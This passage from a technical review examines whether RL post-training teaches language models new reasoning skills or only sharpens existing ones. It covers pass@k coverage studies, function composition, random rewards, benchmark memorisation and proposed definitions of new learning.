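A change to the reward corrected much of this. Under the *unlikeliness reward*, a correct proof earns 75% of the usual reward if it is the most probable in its group, and nearly all of it if it is the least probable. Together with a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, this substantially improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. During its single pass through the training theorems, the best version proved 8,065 of them at least once, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for a model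 that did not learn. At least part of the narrowing under GRPO therefore comes from the algorithm and its settings.

### Tasks where coverage grows

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, drew 1,024 answers per problem on a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The run had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total.

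Their most common result, especially in mathematics, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, which agreed with Yue and colleagues' finding. But on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection of generated puzzles, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose on this task, although its pass@1 fell. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics with some code moved Qwen's pass@1024 in opposite directions.

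ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged RL can broaden coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with it, since the large gains usually appear where the base model's coverage starts low. The BoxNet result took 200 steps, all on mathematics, which suggests that a very long run is not always necessary.

But RL can raise pass@1024 without teaching the model a new ability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues model an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Suppose the base model chooses the right strategy for a problem once in 10,000 attempts and always carries it out correctly. In 1,024 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. If RL makes that strategy 100 times as likely, success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain, even though the base model could already use the strategy. RL can also lower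 coverage by making a strategy rarer when the training problems don't need it.

To compare strategies directly, they drew 16 answers from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions and had a language model group the answers by approach. The base model used an average of 3.24 approaches per question, and the RL-trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers followed an approach that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacks an approach. If it used an approach 5% of the time, that approach would be absent from 44% of 16-answer samples.

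*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL. The base model would solve some of these problems without any training if it made more attempts. A problem that it solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of showing at least one in the next 256. The RL model's results should therefore be compared with a fresh set of answers from the base model.

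Another experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty by measuring pass@256 on whole benchmarks. When updates came only from problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from problems that the model already solved more often could lower it. A standard run mixes both kinds of problem. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% that the base model had solved, so most of the change would not show in the total.

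### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can teach new skills by combining old ones. They dispute the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, and cite *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, for the same view. They suspect that ordinary benchmarks are a poor place to look for new skills, because base models already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

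Their problems can't have appeared in the pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a reversed copy of the string. Applying the first and then the second turns "aab" into "ab" and then "abba". The experiment had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered problems about single functions with the definitions in view. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function does.
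2. The model then trained on 50,000 problems that named the functions without defining them. RL used 16 answers per problem and rewarded only a correct final string.

Tests used functions that had not appeared in the second stage. These are the approximate scores for different kinds of second-stage training:

| Second-stage training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
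| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on the model's own correct two-function answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

On problems with one or two functions, the lead of RL with combined functions shrank as the number of attempts k grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. On puzzles with three numbers, the model's accuracy rose from about 17% to 35%, although its RL training had included only string problems.

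This is strong evidence that the RL-trained model could do something its starting model almost never did, but it is less clear that the ability was new to Llama. The starting model had just trained on about 116,000 answers about single functions, and in more than half of its failures on three-function problems it ignored the combination. The fine-tuning may have taught it to expect only one function, in which case RL partly restored the habit of reading the whole expression. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that improved this kind of reasoning with examples in the prompt, and a similar prompt would be a useful control.

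Other experiments disagree about when RL teaches composition. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned each part of a chained algebra problem separately improved with RL on the chained problems only if its earlier supervised data included some two-part examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first had supervised training on combined problems reached about 40%, and RL then raised it to 50%.

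These results are consistent if RL needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their starting model could solve in some attempts, and the skill carried over to longer chains. Training directly on four functions gives RL almost nothing to reinforce. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds that the starting model must also know the separate skills. The lead from RL lasted up to 512 attempts when it knew them and vanished by 32 attempts when it did not.

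RL on separate skills is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at individual mathematical skills but rarely at problems that needed two of them together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL on programming tasks did carry over to combined tasks, but accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. The largest changes that RL has clearly produced in these controlled settings are therefore combinations of steps the model already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the same for a small artificial language in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where RL turned weak procedures from pretraining into reliable ones.

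### Larger models and heavier RL

Many of these studies use little RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but solved after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time. The paper concludes that short RL mostly brings out existing abilities, but that longer training can modestly improve reasoning when a model has room to improve.

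*KARL* (2026) makes the clearest claim from a larger model that RL goes beyond sharpening. It trained GLM 4.5 Air as an agent for knowledge tasks over three rounds of RL and measured the best score among k attempts. One attempt by the trained model matched eight by the starting model, and two attempts did better than sixteen. But if one attempt matches eight, two would match sixteen even if RL had only made existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the starting model eventually would.

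RL may still be more likely to add new abilities to agents that use tools, because a solution can depend on several steps that each use the result of the last. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found five multi-step search questions that were solvable only after RL and one that was solvable only before it, with 64 attempts from the starting model. On those five, the starting model usually found the right first document but failed to turn it into a useful second search. A five-to-one split would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of how often RL fixes this kind of failure.

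Researchers did not try to match a model like KARL in any of the sampling, cue, steering or token-borrowing experiments in the earlier sections. The largest base models in those experiments with an RL-trained counterpart had 32 billion parameters, and many of the counterparts had only a few hundred steps of RL on mathematics. The companies with the strongest reasoning models generally do not release the base versions, so outside researchers can't run the comparison on those models.

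## What a match proves about reweighting and new learning

Several of the experiments in the earlier sections support an argument with four steps:

1. An intervention that leaves the base model's weights unchanged raises its accuracy to that of an RL-trained model.
2. The intervention adds no ability of its own.
3. The base model must therefore have had the ability already.
4. RL must therefore have done no more than reweight the base model's answers.

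Each step needs further assumptions, and the experiments support some of these better than others.

### Equal accuracy

Two methods with the same accuracy can solve different problems. If each solves 250 problems out of 500, they may share all 250 or none. Zhang and colleagues found a less extreme difference when they tested power sampling on MATH-500. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy by 2.35 points. Over eight runs, however, ordinary sampling solved ten problems that power sampling never solved, and power sampling solved only two that ordinary sampling never solved. Power sampling gained accuracy mainly by succeeding more often on problems that both could solve.

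A match can also disappear when the test changes. Sparse replacement and RL had almost the same pass@1 on AIME but were six points apart at 256 attempts. Olmo-3-7B's opening cue matched RL on MATH-500 but not on AIME.

Format sometimes accounts for part of the gap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, which wraps a problem in conversation markers, sharply lowered the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5 base models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with the template, much of the gain only restored the accuracy the untrained model had with greedy decoding and no template. An intervention that closes such a gap may therefore have fixed only the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in RL papers with official and standardised evaluations, argue that RL should at least beat worked examples or a step-by-step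 instruction in the prompt, which require no training.

### What each intervention takes from outside

Leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee that an intervention adds nothing. A decoder that copied every token from a stronger model would also leave the weights unchanged. What matters is how much help comes from outside the base model, and whether that help depends on the problem. This table ranks four interventions from least outside help to most:

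| Intervention | Outside help | Depends on the problem? | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | One exponent | No | 18% to 87% on MATH-500 |
| Opening cue | Two fixed tokens | No | 35% to over 100%, depending on model and benchmark |
| Category vectors | 5 to 15 vectors, and a reasoning model's signals | Yes | About 76% on average for RL-trained pairs |
| Borrowed tokens | The RL-trained model's choice at about 4% of positions | Yes | 90.5% on AIME |

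Of the interventions, power sampling best supports the claim that the intervention itself adds no ability. Power sampling adds only an exponent to the base model, and a single number cannot contain solutions to hundreds of problems. It uses much more computation than ordinary sampling, but the base model does all of it.

The opening cue also adds very little information. Choosing one of 20 candidate openings takes about 4.3 bits, and even a free choice of any two tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 34 bits. The same cue also has to serve every problem. It can lead the model into a way of working that it has already learned, including one learned from reasoning traces in mid-training, but it cannot supply a solution.

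Steering is harder to judge because the reasoning model reads each problem and influences when and how the base model is steered. The reasoning model's signals do not seem to be enough by themselves. When Venhoff and colleagues used the same kind of signals for the distilled models, the two smallest pairs recovered almost nothing and the 14B and 32B pairs recovered about 15% to 20%. The signals help only if the vectors can make the base model write the right kind of text.

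Borrowed tokens could encode a whole answer, and so could the choice and timing of steering vectors. An average AIME answer contains about 250 borrowed tokens, far more than it would take to spell out its final result.

On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain, while borrowed tokens closed most of the gap to RL. The method that recovered more therefore gives weaker evidence about whether RL reweights existing abilities or teaches new ones. The best counterexample is a two-token cue for Qwen3-14B that matched RL on six mathematics benchmarks, although that RL run was short.

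RL with random rewards changes a model's weights without adding outside information about which answers are correct. If such training also closes the gap between the base model and the RL-trained model, the improvement must come from what the model already had and from the training prompts.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness reward with weaker or meaningless ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. These were the gains after 300 steps:

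| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the untrained model's 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each answer had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any result inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct ones, but both gains depend on the starting score. Wang and colleagues got a starting score of 63.3% with a different prompt. Measured from that score, the gain from random rewards would be about 7.5 points, roughly a third of the original gain, and the gain from correct rewards would be about 15 points, roughly half of the original.

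Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call *code reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have added about ten points to overall accuracy, less than half of the actual gain.

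They also tested the habit without training, by forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy to 64.4%, a gain 52% as large as the one from training with correct rewards. The sentence works like the opening cues in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no effective habit of this kind to bring out.

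Code reasoning does not fully explain the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500. Training on correct answers also followed a different course, with code use rising at first and then falling as the model got better at reasoning in words.

A random reward can have a systematic effect because of the limit that GRPO puts on each update. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and suppose the limit is 20%:

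- Above r = 1.2, a good score no longer pushes the probability up, but a bad score still pushes it down.
- Below r = 0.8, a bad score no longer pushes the probability down, but a good score still pushes it up.
- Between these limits, random pushes in the two directions cancel on average.

The net effect is to pull a token's probability back when it has moved too far, but this is uneven for likely tokens. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit. That is impossible, so the only net push on it is upwards. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already favours, much as sharpening does.

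Researchers disagree about whether this mechanism is strong enough to explain the gains. In Shao and colleagues' tests, runs without the limit did not show the same rise in accuracy and code use, but the results varied greatly with the random seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a literature review, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

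### Memorised benchmarks

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

The rate of exact completion depended strongly on the age of the benchmark:

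| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorised many of the questions, but weaker evidence that they had memorised the answers, because a model that can reconstruct a question can then try to solve it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, and recalling stored answers cannot explain that. But when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code.

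Wu and colleagues then trained on problems that could not have leaked into the model's earlier training data. A program generated arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps, and the reward measured how close the model's result was to the true value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its average reward rose above the best it had achieved in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500.

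Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too. They trained versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points of pretraining and mid-training, and tested them on synthetic grade-school arithmetic. These are the average gains after 500 steps:

| Tokens of text seen | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
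|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion (early pretraining) | not reported with the gains | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion (late pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion more, from mid-training | 13.5% | not reported with the gains | 26.8 points |

Memorised test problems cannot explain the last figure, but the effect is not dependable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain. Across the twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points.

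Mao and colleagues also separated the effect of the model from the effect of answer quality. They trained a late-pretraining version and an early mid-training version on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the pretraining version, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining version gained 0.6. With answers from the mid-training version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference in their gains.

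Another of their tests replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction evidently lets training strengthen some general way of answering maths problems. But picking out the best run requires the correct answers to the test problems, so the average gains are the fairer measure.

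Both groups may be right. Random rewards could help when a model has learned a good way of answering, from leaked benchmarks or mid-training data, but seldom uses it. They could do little when the task is hard for the model. This is difficult to confirm because the groups used different models and problems.

Memorisation is most worrying for the power-sampling results. Karan and Du's closest match on MATH-500 used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed most of the questions. A model gives high probability to a solution it has memorised, so a sampler that favours likely text would tend to find it. Power sampling improved scores by only about three points on the 2026 AIME, which was held after these models were trained. That small gain is consistent with memorisation, but also with the problems being too hard for the sampler.

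Cues and borrowed tokens held up better on newer problems. With its cue, Qwen3-14B scored within a point of its RL-trained version on AIME 2025. Sparse replacement recovered about as much of the gap there as it did on the 2022 and 2023 contests. Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3, so new problems are still the safer test for all of these models.

### Where sharpening and reward disagree

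Even if the base model had the ability and did not merely remember the answers, RL may have done something different from the intervention that matched it. Suppose a base model can write 37 different answers to a problem. Thirty are correct and have a probability of 1% each, and seven are wrong and have a probability of 10% each. Sharpening at α = 4 raises every probability to the fourth power:

- correct answers: 30 × 0.01⁴ = 0.0000003
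- wrong answers: 7 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0007

After rescaling, the correct answers have a combined probability of 0.0000003 / 0.0007003, or about 0.04%. Reweighting by reward instead multiplies each correct answer's probability by a constant. If the constant is 10, the correct answers have a combined weight of 3 and the wrong ones still have 0.7, so the model answers correctly about 81% of the time (3 / 3.7).

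| | Base model | Sharpened (α = 4) | Correct answers × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 correct answers | 30% | 0.04% | 81% |
| 7 wrong answers | 70% | 99.96% | 19% |

Talwar and colleagues write both procedures as the same formula with different rewards, but on this problem the two procedures move the model in opposite directions.

When the seven likely answers are correct, sharpening raises accuracy from 70% to 99.96%, and the reward raises it to 96%. On a benchmark with 80% such problems and 20% like the one in the table, the base model would score 62%, the sharpened model 80% and the rewarded model 93%. Sharpening would close 58% of the gap between the base and rewarded models, even though the sharpened model would almost always fail on problems whose likely answers are wrong.

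A high recovered gap for power sampling is therefore evidence about the benchmark as well as about RL, because it means that the base model's likely answers to most of the problems are correct. Finding out whether RL does more than sharpen requires problems where the base model's most likely answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' AIME results suggest that it does, since RL nearly doubled accuracy and power sampling added almost nothing, but the sampler may have failed to reach its target on such long answers.

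The factor of 10 also depends on a checker, which the trained model does not have on a new problem. When the base model gives wrong answers higher probability than right ones, either the difference between them is encoded in its weights in some other form, or training has to create it.

### Reweighting needs a rate

Without a limit on the amount of reweighting, the claim that RL only reweights is true of almost any training, because every finite answer has some probability under the base model. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would produce a particular 700-token solution with a probability of about 10⁻³⁶²³, so training it to solve math problems well would count as reweighting.

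The claim becomes testable once it includes a success rate. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a solution on each attempt, finding it takes about a million attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts, the chance is about 0.1%, so the solution is unavailable to users in practice.

RL can't directly reach a one-in-a-million solution either. In the run by Cheng, Huang and colleagues on 48,000 mathematics problems, the model wrote about 34 answers to each problem during training, so such a solution to one of those problems would have had about a 0.003% chance of appearing. Suppose that after such a run the model solved the problem 10% of the time. The reweighting formula can describe this increase with β set to about 0.086. But the checker would almost certainly never have rewarded that solution, so the increase must have come from training on other problems, which most people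 would call learning.

One can count how many times RL doubles the success rate instead of using a yes-or-no cutoff. An increase from one in a thousand to one in five is between seven and eight doublings, and an increase from one in a million to one in ten is almost seventeen. Zhang and colleagues' AIME average rose from 10.00% to 19.32%, or about one doubling. An average can hide much larger changes on individual problems, and measuring those takes many samples from the base model.

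### What could count as new learning

Information theory does not settle whether training teaches a model something new or only reweights what it already has. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematics question with a single correct answer already determines that answer, so training cannot add information about it in the usual sense. But training can change how much of that information a model is able to use. The rules of Go, for example, determine the best move in every position, but a beginner who has read them does not yet play well.

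Mao and colleagues propose a measure called *reachability*, which is the best average performance that training can achieve from a given starting model under fixed conditions:

Reach_B(θ₀) = the highest average of J(A_B(θ₀)), over all allowed training methods A

Here θ₀ is the starting model, J is the score on the task, and A_B(θ₀) is the model that method A produces with a training budget of B. The average is over the randomness in training. If the allowed methods cannot use information about which answers are correct, reachability measures how much ability was dormant in the starting model.

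One could define new learning as whatever correct rewards add beyond the gain from random rewards. Sceptics of RL could accept this definition because it credits the model with everything it can do without being told what is right. But it can count too much as new. The late-pretraining version of OLMo 2 gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. Yet 500 steps of RL probably did not teach grade-school arithmetic to a model trained on almost four trillion tokens. The correct rewards probably helped it settle on a way of answering that it had already learned, and this definition would count that improvement as new learning.

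Under another definition, based on success rates, an ability is new if the base model fails in a fixed number of attempts and the RL-trained model succeeds often. Those who think RL teaches new skills could accept this definition if the number of attempts is realistic, and skeptics could accept it if the base model gets the best available prompt, opening and sampler. Yuan and colleagues come close to meeting it with their string functions, where the RL-trained model's lead kept growing as the number of attempts rose to 1,024, but they did not look for the base model's best prompt.

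Both sides would have to fix the conditions before seeing the results:

- The problems must be newer than the base model's training data, or a program must generate them.
- The base model may use any prompt, opening or sampler that draws on neither a stronger model nor the correct answers to the test problems.
- Both models get the same number of attempts and, as far as possible, the same amount of computation.

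The number of attempts to allow the base model is the hardest part to agree on. Many abilities would count as new if the limit were 16, but very few would if it were a million. Whatever the limit, a conclusion that an ability is new is provisional, because someone may later find a prompt or an opening that brings it out of the base model. A conclusion that the base model already had the ability is more secure, as long as the intervention that brought it out did not supply the answer.

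The blog post *Is RL just distribution sharpening?* mentions a case that the mathematics benchmarks don't cover. Pretraining text may not include records of a model using tools or acting in an RL environment. A base model might then have no likely answers in the right format for sharpening to amplify, though a few examples in the prompt could be enough to supply the format.
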